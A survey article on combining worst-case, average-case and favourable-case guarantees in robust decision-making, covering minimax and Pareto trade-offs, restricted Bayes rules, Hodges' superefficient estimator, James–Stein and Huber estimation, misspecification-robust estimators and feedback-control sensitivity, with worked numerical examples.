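# Combining worst-case, average-case and best-case guarantees in control, algorithms and machine learning

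## The three guarantees and how they can conflict

Robust decision-making is the study of how to choose a rule or design whose results depend on circumstances the designer does not control. It has branches in statistics, control engineering, operations research, computer science and machine learning, and people in all of them compare designs by their guarantees. A worst-case guarantee is an upper bound on loss that holds in every circumstance within a stated set. An average-case guarantee is an upper bound on expected loss under a stated probability distribution. A favourable-case guarantee is an upper bound on loss that holds under a stated helpful condition, such as a correct model of the system or an accurate forecast.

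A sea wall sized for typical tides is cheaper in calm years than one high enough for any conceivable tide, but it ends up costing more if an extreme tide makes it fail. Most of the theory concerns how much of one guarantee a designer has to give up for another, which ranges from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the problem.

### Policy, environment and cost

A policy is the rule under design: an estimator, a controller, an algorithm or a trained model that turns observations into actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general form for decisions made in sequence. There a policy maps every possible history of observed states and past actions to a probability distribution over the next action, so it may remember and it may randomise. The environment is everything the designer does not choose, whether that is a true parameter, a disturbance,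 an input or an opponent. Write J(π, e) for the cost of policy π in environment e, with lower numbers better. (Authors who work with rewards flip the sign and look for the smallest reward where others look for the largest cost.) The three quantities are then:

- Worst-case cost: W(π) = the maximum of J(π, e) over all e in a set E.
- Average cost: A(π) = the expected value of J(π, e) when e follows a distribution P.
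- Favourable-case cost: F(π) = the maximum of J(π, e) over all e in G, the part of E where the helpful condition holds.

If the helpful condition involves chance, such as data arriving at random, F(π) is an expectation under that condition.

In *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*, Garatti and Campi (2013) find a drawback in both the worst-case and average-case approaches. The worst-case approach suits moderate uncertainty but is too conservative when uncertainty is large, as they think it almost always is for outside disturbances. The average-case approach is less conservative but doesn't let the user adjust the level of protection.

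Each number means little without the object it refers to. Choosing a smaller E can by itself improve a worst-case figure a good deal. *Instance and Universally Optimal Bounds for Imprecise Pareto Fronts* (2026) gives a clear example from geometry, in which an algorithm at first knows only a region for each of n points and must later build a structure from their exact positions. When the regions may overlap, every algorithm needs time of order n log n on some input. The paper reports that when the regions are disjoint disks of equal size, algorithms that prepare in advance finish the later stage in time of order n.

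The favourable case also needs a careful definition. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a summary of decision rules from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, includes the maximax principle, which is to pick whatever strategy is required for the best possible outcome. A stopped clock is excellent by that standard because it is exactly right twice a day. A favourable-case guarantee is more demanding because the designer has to name the condition G beforehand and the bound has to hold throughout G.

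The three guarantees never contradict one another logically. Because G lies inside E, a policy whose cost is at most 5 throughout E also has a cost of at most 5 in G. If P puts no weight outside E, the policy's average cost is at most 5 too. The guarantees can conflict over how tight the bounds are, because the policy with the lowest possible W may have a high A. An average bound also gives only weak protection against rare events. If costs are never negative and the average is at most 2.8, an environment with probability 0.1 can cost at most 28, but one with a probability of one in a million could cost 2.8 million.

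### Proof, sampling and testing

The type of a guarantee is separate from the evidence for it. A proof derives the bound from a mathematical description of the policy and the environment. The proof covers every environment in E, including those nobody has examined individually, but the bound no longer applies if the real system can do something the description leaves out.

A statistical guarantee is based on a sample. It assumes that the sampled environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as those in which the system will be used, and it holds only with a stated confidence. For example, after 3,000 independent trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.1%. If a failure costs a million dollars, the average loss could still be about a thousand dollars per use.

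A random sample of environments can bound the probability that a design exceeds a given cost, but without further assumptions it can't bound the maximum cost, since the worst environment may not be in the sample. Garatti and Campi base a design method on this probability bound. Their algorithm draws environments at random, finds the design whose worst cost over the draws is smallest, and then discards some of the draws so that the cost can come down further. For every design along the way, it gives a cost level and a limit on the probability of exceeding it. The cost must be convex in the design variables (a straight line between two points on the cost curve never dips below the curve), but it can depend on the environment in any way.

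Testing is the weakest of the three, at least as a source of upper bounds. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes falsification, which is the search for any disturbance that makes a system fail, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the failure probability. Only the estimate leads to a statistical guarantee. A successful falsification proves a lower bound on the worst case, because W(π) must be at least as large as the cost just observed. An unsuccessful one shows only that a particular search found no failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) therefore treats formal reachability analysis, which bounds the states a system can get into, as a separate family of methods. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* says that nobody can guarantee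 the safety of complex autonomous systems in the physical world in all situations, and instead evaluates whether a system is acceptably safe.

### Four policies in three environments

A small table shows most of the ways the guarantees can conflict. The entries are costs, and the headings give the probability of each environment.

| Policy | Favourable (0.3) | Ordinary (0.6) | Hostile (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
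|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 2 | 20 | 3.2 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 5 |

A is best in the favourable environment (0), C is best on average (2.8), and B and D share the best worst case (5). No policy here achieves all three figures.

B and D are both minimax policies, meaning that their worst-case cost is the smallest attainable. Yet D costs less than B in the favourable environment and the same in the other two, so there is never a reason to use B. The minimax criterion ranks them equally because it depends only on the largest entry in each row. Minimax policies can be needlessly costly in the same way in sequential problems, where the waste is harder to spot.

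Grand-Clément has an example that reduces to a machine with two buttons. In model 1 the first button pays 1, and in model 2 the second button pays 4. The wrong button pays nothing and leaves the machine unchanged, and each period of delay halves the payment. No policy can guarantee more than 1, because model 1 never pays more. One policy that guarantees 1 is to press the first button and, if nothing happens, press the second. This returns 1 in model 1 and 2 in model 2. Another is to waste a period by pressing the first button twice before trying the second, which returns 1 in either model. Both policies are optimal for the worst case, but the second returns half as much as the first in model 2 and no more in model 1.

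In principle, a simple way to avoid this waste is to take all the policies with the best worst case and choose one with the best total return across the models (or the best average, with positive weight on every model). Grand-Clément uses this tie-break to prove that at least one worst-case optimum is free of such waste, provided the set of attainable returns is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). Researchers in robust optimisation have also studied how to find these Pareto-efficient solutions.

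The average column has a different weakness, which is that its ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05, which makes the hostile environment half as likely as before. The average of A drops to 2.3 and that of C to 2.6, so A becomes the best policy on average although no cost in the table has changed. A costs 1 less than C in each of the two milder environments and 13 more in the hostile one, so A has the lower average exactly when the hostile probability is below 1 in 14, or about 7.1%. With 100 past observations and a true frequency of 10%, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 3 percentage points. That is about the distance between 10% and the 7.1% threshold, so a hundred observations are too few to tell whether A or C is better on average. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* gives a general version of this calculation,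 which finds the smallest change in the probabilities that would rank a different option first.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a measure of the same fragility. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected cost over a set of distributions around a nominal model, the designer's best guess. Their measure, worst-case sensitivity, is the rate at which that worst expected cost rises as the set begins to grow from the nominal model alone. If total variation (in effect, the amount of probability that has moved) defines the set, the sensitivity is the range of the cost, which is 20 for A, 6 for C, 1 for D and 0 for B.

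So the sensitivity measure correctly identifies A as fragile, but it also ranks B as more robust than D, even though D is never worse than B. B's expected cost is 5 under every distribution, so it is perfectly predictable but still a poor choice. The problem comes from using sensitivity on its own. Ranking by worst expected cost can never put B ahead of D, because D's expected cost is no higher than B's under any distribution.

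### The Pareto frontier

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of attainable guarantees that nothing else dominates, so no entry can improve without another getting worse. In the table, the values for the favourable, average and worst cases are (0, 3.2, 20) for A, (1, 2.8, 7) for C and (4, 4.7, 5) for D. These three are on the frontier, but B, at (5, 5, 5), is not because D dominates it.

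Which policies belong there depends on which guarantees are considered. If the best case is ignored, A no longer belongs there either, because C does better both on average and in the worst case.

The conflict also depends on what the policies may do. In the two-button machine, a policy without memory has to press the first button with the same probability every time, and its best worst-case return is about 0.93, which it gets in both models. A policy with memory does better in both, getting 1 in one model and 2 in the other, because if the first button does nothing, it can tell that model 2 is the true one. An apparent trade-off between two models can be a sign that the policy isn't using its observations.

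A common way to look for points on the frontier is to give each objective a weight and optimise the weighted sum. Grand-Clément proves that strictly positive weights always lead to an undominated policy. When policies may use their whole history and randomise, the attainable returns form a convex set, so each point of the frontier maximises some weighted sum. But even with only two candidate models of how the system moves, optimising the average return across them is NP-hard in general, and so is optimising the worse of the two returns. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect none.

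For some families of policies, the frontier can also have a statistical guarantee. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) studies decisions that protect against every outcome in a set of adjustable size. A larger set lowers the chance that the true outcome falls outside it but increases regret, the extra loss compared with a decision-maker who knew the outcome. The paper uses data to compute upper bounds on both quantities at each size, so a user can choose a point on the frontier using these bounds.

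### Minimising the worst case or limiting it

Designers often say that they care about the worst case when what they have in mind is a limit. The two lead to different problems:

- Minimise W(π).
- Minimise A(π) among the policies with W(π) ≤ L, where L is a fixed limit.

With the table's original probabilities, D has the lowest average loss, 4.7, among policies whose worst-case loss is at most 5. If the limit is raised to 7, C is best, with an average loss of 2.8. The difference of 1.9 is the price of robustness here, meaning the average performance given up for the better worst case. Raising the limit beyond 7 changes nothing, because C has the lowest average loss of all the policies. No policy meets a limit of 4.

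The right formulation depends on where the limit comes from. If a bridge safely carries any load up to 7, whatever a design gives up to keep the load to 5 is wasted. If any load above 5 brings the bridge down, C's low average doesn't justify choosing it. The limited version also rules out B without a separate tie-break, because it uses the average to choose among the policies that meet the limit.

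Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky (2021), in *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty*, study a Mars rover that will learn only later which of several targets it must reach. In the meantime, it can reduce its expected cost by heading towards a well-chosen waypoint. They develop separate methods for minimising the average cost, the worst-case cost, and the average cost subject to a limit on bad outcomes. If the limit allows a bad outcome with some small probability, the best choice of waypoint is random. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) addresses a problem with the same structure in machine learning, where the settings of a trained system are chosen to minimise one risk while keeping another below a set level.

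Garatti and Campi warn against loosening a worst-case requirement by shrinking the set E evenly. In ten dimensions, a box with sides 70% as long has under 3% of the original volume, so this seemingly mild concession drops over 97% of the cases if they are equally likely. Leaving out a much smaller region can often reduce the cost by the same amount, provided that region is responsible for the high cost. Finding it is hard in general, and their algorithm only approximates it.

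### Why a little protection can be cheap

Moving from C to D raises the average by 1.9 and lowers the worst case by only 2. When the design can vary continuously, the first steps away from the average-case optimum often raise the average far less for each unit they take off the worst case, as can be shown with elementary calculus.

Let x be the design and x* the one with the lowest average cost A. If A is smooth and x* is not up against any constraint, the slope of A at x* is zero. A step of size t in any direction therefore raises A by an amount proportional to t², plus smaller terms. The worst-case cost W need not be flat at x*. If some direction reduces the cost of every environment tied for worst at x*, a step of size t in that direction reduces W by an amount proportional to t. For small t, W therefore falls by much more than A rises.

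Suppose a design x has loss x² in an ordinary environment, which occurs with probability 0.9, and loss (10 − x)² in a hostile one, which occurs with probability 0.1. The average loss is 9 + (x − 1)², so the best design on average is x = 1, with an average of 9 and a worst case of 81. Moving to x = 1.1 adds only 0.01 to the average and takes 1.79 off the worst case. At x = 2, the average is 10 and the worst case is 64. Each further step of the same size adds more to the average and takes less off the worst case. The last unit, from x = 4 to the minimax design at x = 5, raises the average by 7 (from 18 to 25) and lowers the worst case by only 11 (from 36 to 25).

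Psychologists noticed this flatness early. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) called the maxima of expected payoff "inevitably quite flat". This was a nuisance for experimenters who hoped that payoffs would push their subjects towards precise behaviour, but it lets a designer depart a little from the optimum without losing much expected payoff.

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) proves that, when data are plentiful, adding a small amount δ of robustness lowers the variance of the reward by order δ and its expected value by only order δ². In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of data, one robustness setting cut the estimated variance on new data by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. In a logistic regression on breast cancer records, a mild setting cut the variance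 by about 33% and also improved the average fit by 1.1%.

These results concern variance, not the largest possible loss. The two are connected because variance measures exposure to small errors in the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that, for small sets of distributions of a common type, protecting against the worst distribution is equivalent, to leading order, to penalising variance. The proof of the 2017 result also requires smooth, strictly concave rewards and does not cover large δ, where the experiments suggest diminishing returns.

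Outside those conditions the argument can break down in several ways. One is that the cost can jump. If any x above 1 requires a second machine at a fixed charge of 3, even the smallest step above 1 costs 3. Choosing from a set of separate policies raises a related problem, and randomising between them doesn't restore the flatness. Every percentage point of probability moved from C to D, from the first to the last, adds 0.019 to the average and takes 0.02 off the expected cost in the hostile environment.

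Hard limits cause a similar problem. Suppose a regulation requires x to be at least 2 in the example above. The permitted design with the lowest average cost is then x = 2, where that cost is already rising, so increasing x by another 0.1 adds 0.21 to it instead of 0.01.

Missing information can eliminate the gain. Suppose there are two equally likely hostile environments, one with cost (10 − x)² and the other with cost (10 + x)². The best average design is x = 0, where the worst-case cost is 100, and changing x in either direction increases that worst case. A policy that could observe which environment it faced would choose a different x for each and do far better.

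Irreversible actions make missing information more harmful, because they take away the chance to learn from a mistake. If the wrong button in the two-button example breaks the machine for good, a policy that presses the first button with probability x has an expected return of x in model 1 and 4(1 − x) in model 2. Any increase in x therefore lowers the expected return in model 2 by four times as much as it raises the one in model 1. The best guaranteed expected return is 0.8, at x = 0.8, where the policy gets 0.8 in both models. The policy that could try again got 1 in model 1 and 2 in model 2. On any single run, in either model, the new policy may still break the machine and get nothing.

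## Statistics since 1950: limiting the worst case while using a best guess

Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, described statistics in terms of policy, environment and cost during the 1940s and collected the theory in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The environment is the true value of an unknown quantity θ, the policy is an estimator or a test, and the cost is the risk, meaning the expected loss at a given θ. Wald proved, under broad conditions, that the minimax rule is also the best average-case rule for one particular prior (a probability distribution over θ). Statisticians call this the least favourable prior, because it makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. Anyone who uses the minimax rule therefore acts as if they believed the least favourable prior, even when the data support a different one.

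Herbert Robbins showed how much accuracy this can sacrifice in *Asymptotically Subminimax Solutions of Compound Statistical Decision Problems* (1951). A statistician has a large batch of separate problems and must decide in each whether θ is −1 or +1, given one observation of it with normal noise of variance 1. The minimax rule goes by the sign of the observation and is wrong 15.9% of the time, whatever the true values are. Using the batch as a whole can reduce the errors. If only a tenth of the true values are +1, the observations will average about −0.8, and a statistician who notices this should answer +1 only when an observation exceeds 1.10. The error rate then falls to 7.0%.

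Robbins's rule estimates the fraction of +1s from the batch and sets the threshold to match. When the true fraction is one half, his rule does slightly worse than the sign rule, by an amount that vanishes as the batch grows. Under a strict minimax criterion, the sign rule is still preferable, because one half is the worst fraction and gains at other fractions don't count.

### A cap on the largest risk

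Hodges and Lehmann (1952) turned such trade-offs into a general method in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They minimise the average risk under a guessed prior, but only among rules whose largest risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount. A Bayes rule minimises average risk under a prior, so statisticians call these solutions restricted Bayes rules.

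Suppose there is one observation X, normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. Reporting X has a risk of 1 at every θ, and no other rule has a largest risk as low as 1. A cap of exactly 1 therefore leaves no room for the guess, and the designer has to allow a cap of 1 + t with t above zero. For each such cap there is a weight ε for which the solution minimises

(1 − ε) × (average risk under the guess) + ε × (largest risk).

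The same rule is also a Bayes rule for an altered prior, which draws θ from the original guess with probability 1 − ε and from a worst-case distribution with probability ε. The worst-case distribution puts all its mass on values of θ where the risk reaches the cap. Reporting X gives a weighted sum of 1, so the best rule's weighted sum is at most 1, and its largest risk is at most 1/ε.

For decades statisticians thought these rules were too messy to compute. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use modern convex optimisation to compute them for any guessed prior. In one example, the prior gives equal probability to θ = −2 and θ = 2. The unrestricted Bayes estimate then always lies between −2 and 2, so if θ is really 10, its squared error is at least 64. The restricted rule with ε = 0.2 also allows for values of θ at zero and beyond ±2.

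| Rule | Average risk if the guess is right | Largest risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bayes rule for the guess | 0.27 | unlimited |
| Restricted Bayes rule, ε = 0.2 | 0.41 | about 1.67 |
| Report X | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ε = 0.05 the average is only 0.31, and with ε = 0.4 it is 0.58. A light cap on the worst case therefore keeps most of the benefit of a good guess. This resembles the flatness argument, except that the starting point here has no worst-case guarantee.

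Koenker and Gu also return to Robbins's idea of estimating the prior from the batch itself. With ε = 0.2 and 100 problems, the estimated version has an average risk of 0.47, against 0.42 when the prior is known. With 1,000 problems, the figures are 0.42 and 0.41. They prove that the largest risk of the estimated version also approaches that of the known-prior version, so estimating the prior doesn't remove the limit on the worst-case risk in large samples.

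Sometimes capping the largest risk does not raise the average risk under the best guess. For example, if θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the best guess puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint, that guess is the least favourable prior. Its Bayes rule is therefore also minimax, with a largest risk of about 0.45.

### One favourable point and the damage around it

Hodges also gave the classic example of what can happen without a cap on the worst case. Suppose n observations have unknown mean θ and variance 1. His estimate of θ is the sample mean, unless that is within n^(−1/4) of 0, in which case the estimate is 0. This rule has a favourable-case guarantee at θ = 0.

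Multiplying the squared error by n makes risks comparable across sample sizes and gives the ordinary sample mean a scaled risk of 1 for every θ. With n = 10,000, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error of the mean is 0.01. If θ = 0, the rule returns 0 unless the sample mean lands ten standard errors away, so the scaled risk is almost 0. If θ = 0.1, the sample mean falls below the cut-off about half the time. The rule then returns 0, which is wrong by 0.1 and gives a scaled loss of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the scaled risk is about 50. The scaled risk peaks at about 69, near θ = 0.088.

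More data moves the problem closer to zero but doesn't remove it. With a million observations the cut-off is about 0.032, and Hodges' rule now does as well as the sample mean at θ = 0.1, but its scaled risk at the new cut-off is about 500. If θ is fixed while n grows, the scaled risk tends to 0 at θ = 0 and to 1 everywhere else, so these limits don't show the high risk near the cut-off. The guarantee holds at each θ separately but not over all θ at once. Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, calculates exact figures for a milder version that halves the sample mean near zero instead of replacing it with 0. Its scaled risk peaks at 2.5 with 100 observations and at 6.0 with 1,000.

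The example contradicted R. A. Fisher's claim that, in large samples, no estimator with a normal limiting distribution could have a smaller variance than the maximum likelihood estimator, which here is the sample mean. Vovk (2008), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, traces the objection to a 1930 letter from Harold Hotelling to Fisher. Statisticians call an estimator superefficient at the points where it beats Fisher's bound.

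Lucien Le Cam announced in 1952 that these points form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which means that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover them all. So Hodges' trick can work at one or several values of θ, but never across a whole interval. Jacob Wolfowitz noticed that Le Cam's first published proof was wrong, and Le Cam and R. R. Bahadur later gave correct proofs for estimators with normal limits. Le Cam also showed that an estimator does badly in a shrinking neighbourhood of any point where it is superefficient. Vovk adds that an estimator that a computer can carry out is superefficient only at numbers that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, and there are only countably many such numbers.

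A set of zero length may still contain the truth with high probability. In Vovk's example, a trial compares two treatments, and a statistician may reasonably give positive probability to there being no difference at all. For that statistician, the gain at zero could be worth a poor result nearby, and it can't be dismissed just because a single point has zero length. However, Hodges' rule has no limit, valid for every sample size, on how poor the nearby result can be.

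Researchers often use something like Hodges' rule without knowing it. When a statistical test shows no clear need for a variable, they drop it and fit the smaller model as if they had planned to from the start. *The costs and benefits of uniformly valid causal inference* (2021) describes how Leeb and Pötscher showed in 2005 that this procedure is superefficient in the same way. In large samples it performs as well as if the right variables had been known beforehand, but that guarantee holds only for each fixed parameter value, not uniformly over all values.

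### Several quantities at once

No estimator of a single mean θ can improve on the sample mean at one value of θ without doing worse at another. Charles Stein found that this is not true for three or more means. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) considers p independent observations, each with variance 1 and its own mean, and takes the sum of the squared errors as the loss. Using the observations themselves as the estimates gives a total risk of p. In 1961 James and Stein gave an explicit rule that, when p is at least 3, has a lower total risk whatever the true means are. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* calls their theorem "a rude shock" to statisticians of the time.

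Their rule multiplies every observation by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared observations. To see why it works, replace p − 2 by an unspecified constant a. An identity due to Stein then gives the total risk as

p − a(2(p − 2) − a) × E(1/S),

where E(1/S) is the expected value of 1/S. The amount subtracted is positive for any a between 0 and 2(p − 2). That range is empty unless p is at least 3, and a = p − 2 gives the largest saving. With ten means that are all zero, the total risk is 2 instead of 10. The saving shrinks towards nothing as the means move away from zero, so the worst case stays at p. Reporting the observations unchanged is thus minimax but wasteful, like policy B in the earlier table of four policies.

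The improvement applies only to the total risk. Suppose that 99 of 100 means are zero and the last is 10. S is then about 200, and the James–Stein rule cuts every observation roughly in half. The total risk drops from 100 to about 51, but the estimate of the exceptional mean is around 5, and its expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25. If each mean belongs to a different hospital or patient, the one with the exceptional value bears nearly all the harm.

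Bradley Efron and Carl Morris limited the risk for any single component in two papers, published in 1971 and 1972. Their limited translation rule shrinks each observation as usual but never moves it by more than a fixed distance k. For a very large mean, the rule nearly always subtracts exactly k, which adds a squared bias of k² to a variance of 1, so the largest risk for any component is 1 + k². The 1971 paper assumes a known prior, and the 1972 paper extends the limit to rules that, like James and Stein's, use the data to set the amount of shrinkage.

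Koenker and Gu show that the limited translation rule closely approximates Hodges and Lehmann's solution for a normal prior. The table gives the trade-off for a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the Bayes rule halves every observation. The averages come from their simulations and the largest risks follow from the formula 1 + k².

| Largest move allowed (k) | Average risk if the prior is right | Largest risk |
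|---:|---:|---:|
| no limit | 0.50 | unlimited |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.98 |
| 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A limit of about one standard deviation keeps 94% of the average saving (0.47 out of 0.50). For the 100 means, a similar limit would reduce the risk for the exceptional mean from about 25 to about 2.

### Bad observations

A designer may also have a good idea of θ but be unsure of the noise distribution. Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964) assumes that a fraction 1 − ε of the observations have normal errors and that the rest have errors from any symmetric distribution. The sample mean then has no worst-case guarantee, since even a small fraction of wild values can make its variance arbitrarily large. Huber's estimator is the value of θ at which the residuals X − θ, each clipped to the range from −k to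 k, sum to zero. He proved that, with the right k, this estimator has the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples. For ε = 10%, the right k is 1.14 standard deviations. In the table, each variance is multiplied by the number of observations.

| Estimator | Normal data | Worst case, 10% symmetric contamination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sample mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
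| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |

Robustness increases the variance by about 8% when the data are normal. Statisticians usually state this as efficiency, the ratio of the best possible variance to the estimator's own, which here is about 92%. Many prefer k = 1.345, which raises the efficiency to 95%.

The limited translation rule also uses clipping, but with the opposite effect on an extreme observation. Efron and Morris leave such an observation almost unchanged because θ itself may be unusual, while Huber discounts it because it may be a mistake. A single observation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so protection against a bad prior can work against protection from bad noise. Koenker and Gu test protection against bad noise in simulations with means spread evenly between 0 and 3. When a fifth of the errors have three times the usual spread, one version with ε = 0.1 lowers the mean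 squared error from 1.00 to 0.65. When the noise is normal, it raises the error from 0.44 to 0.50. The two protections can be combined, but Koenker and Gu call the choice of settings "a delicate issue".

Huber's symmetry assumption also excludes bias from the analysis. If a tenth of the observations are all far too high, their errors don't cancel out, and his estimator with k = 1.14 is off by about 0.17 standard deviations however much data there is. With only 100 observations, the square of that bias is already about twice the variance. The median is off by about 0.14, and Huber proved that no estimator that shifts along with the data can guarantee a smaller bias. So although the median does worse on both measures in the table, it has the best guarantee on bias when the bad observations may all fall on one side.

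The breakdown point, a cruder measure of protection, is the smallest fraction of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One observation is enough for the sample mean, while the median requires half of them. Fitting a line is harder because Huber's method clips only the vertical residuals, so a single point far out along the horizontal axis can pull the line close enough to make its own residual small. Statisticians later designed regression methods with a breakdown point of 50%. A common one, the S-estimator, picks the line with the smallest robust measure of residual spread, but its efficiency is only about 29% under normal data.

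Víctor Yohai combined the two properties in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (1987). His MM-estimator works in three steps:

1. Fit a line with a method that has a high breakdown point, whatever its efficiency.
2. Measure the spread of the residuals from that line in a way that outliers can't inflate, and keep this figure fixed.
3. Starting from the same line, look for a better fit under a loss that levels off for large residuals, with its width set to give high efficiency, usually 95%.

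The final fit must have a total loss no higher than the initial line's. If a minority of corrupted points pulled the line far away, the good points would all have large residuals and the loss would go up, so that line couldn't be the final fit. The MM-estimator therefore keeps the initial line's breakdown point, which can be as high as 50%, and it also has 95% efficiency on normally distributed data.

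Outliers that are close enough to look plausible can still bias the fit. A breakdown point of 50% keeps the error finite when fewer than half the points are bad, but the error can be large. At the usual setting of 95% efficiency, a point three standard deviations from the line still gets about 35% of full weight, whereas the S-estimator gives it none. A tight cluster of such points can pull the final fit further than it would pull the initial one. Some statisticians accept 85% efficiency to reduce this bias.

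### A model that may be wrong

Applied researchers are often unsure whether an assumption holds. An economist may have a precise estimate that is biased if it fails, and a noisier estimate that doesn't depend on it. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) consider how to combine the two estimates when nobody knows how large the bias could be.

One of their examples estimates the effect of an extra newspaper on turnout in American presidential elections. The restricted estimate, which relies on the effect being much the same everywhere, is 0.26 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09. The unrestricted estimate is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.14. Researchers usually test whether the two differ significantly and, if they don't, use the restricted one. This is another form of Hodges' rule, and it performs worst when the bias is moderate. Near the threshold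 of the test, its mean squared error is at least 75% higher than that of always using the unrestricted estimate.

Armstrong and colleagues compare each method with an oracle, an imaginary statistician who knows the size of the bias but not its direction, and who protects against a bias of exactly that size. They look for the estimator whose mean squared error exceeds the oracle's by the smallest percentage in the worst case. For the newspaper data, the best estimator's error is at most 44% above the oracle's. Always using the unrestricted estimate can give an error 145% above the oracle's, because that estimate is less precise than it could be when the assumption is true.

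A simpler rule gets within 46% of the oracle. It moves the unrestricted estimate towards the restricted one by at most 0.64 standard errors of the difference between them, and reports the restricted estimate if the two are closer than that. Like Efron and Morris's rule, it limits how far the estimate can move. Here the standard error of the difference is about 0.107, so the estimate moves by 0.07, from 0.43 to 0.36. If the assumption holds, the mean squared error is about 40% lower than that of the unrestricted estimate, and however badly the assumption fails, the error is at most about 25% higher.

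How well this works depends largely on the gap between the two standard errors. When the restricted estimate is far more precise, no method can stay near the oracle at every level of bias, and the best compromise puts so much weight on that estimate that it risks severe errors. Armstrong and colleagues then cap the largest risk, as Hodges and Lehmann did. They find that a cap at 50% above the risk of the unrestricted estimate still allows large gains when the bias is small.

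Confidence intervals gain less from a good guess than estimates do. An interval that is valid for every possible bias must be nearly as long on average as the one around the unrestricted estimate, even if the bias is zero. A researcher can therefore get a better estimate when the assumption is right but can't validly claim to be much more certain of it. In the newspaper example, an interval of the usual length centred on the simple rule's estimate has coverage between 93% and 98%, depending on the bias. Choosing an estimate with a test and then using that estimate's interval can reduce coverage to 67%.

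In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), Andrews, Li and Shang study the case where the whole probability model of the data may be wrong. They minimise the worst case, over other distributions of the data, of the expected loss minus a penalty that grows with distance from the nominal model. The user can also declare certain features of the model trustworthy. With squared-error loss and large samples, they find that ordinary maximum likelihood is still optimal if the user trusts no such features, or trusts only the averages of certain statistics. Robustness in their sense then doesn't reduce performance under the nominal model, because the same rule is best under both that model and the penalised worst case. This doesn't contradict Huber's results, because he let a fixed fraction of the data be arbitrarily bad without any penalty for distance.

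If the user also trusts higher moments, such as variances, the best rule adds a linear correction to maximum likelihood. Economists who distrust a model often discard most of its implications and fit only a few averages. Andrews and colleagues show that this practice is suboptimal unless the economist is extremely averse to misspecification.

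## Feedback control to 1978: optimal on average, with no safety margin

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurement to correct it, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. A wrong model of the plant can make a working machine oscillate until it breaks, whereas in the estimation problems above, a wrong model makes an answer less accurate.

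Suppose a hill would slow a car by d if the throttle stayed where it was, and let y be the speed the car still loses with the controller on. The controller adds back L times y, where L is the loop gain, so y = d − Ly, which gives y = d/(1 + L). With a loop gain of 9, the car loses a tenth of the speed it would otherwise lose. The ratio S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function. Feedback reduces a disturbance where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1.

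Amplification happens because engines and sensors take time to respond, so engineers calculate L at each frequency ω, in radians per second (1 rad/s is one cycle every 6.3 seconds). L is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the correction and whose angle gives the lag. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error. If it is also exactly as strong as the error, L is −1, S is infinite and the oscillation sustains itself.

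The gain margin is the range of factors by which the true loop gain can differ from the model's before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees. At 10 rad/s, a phase margin of 60° allows about 0.1 seconds of unexpected delay. Both margins are worst-case guarantees, but each assumes that only its own kind of error is present. They are closely related to S, because |S| = 1/|1 + L| and |1 + L| is the distance from L to −1. Where |S| is 4, for example, L is only 0.25 from −1.

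### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs showed in the 1940s that |S| can't be small at every frequency, and in 1983 James Freudenberg presented a version of the result for unstable plants. If the controller stabilises the loop, and the loop gain falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, then

∫ ln|S| dω, from 0 to ∞, = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

If a system has an unstable pole with real part p, some deviation grows like e^(pt) without control. Unstable poles in the controller also contribute to the integral. If neither the system nor the controller has unstable poles, the integral is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification (on a log scale) at others.

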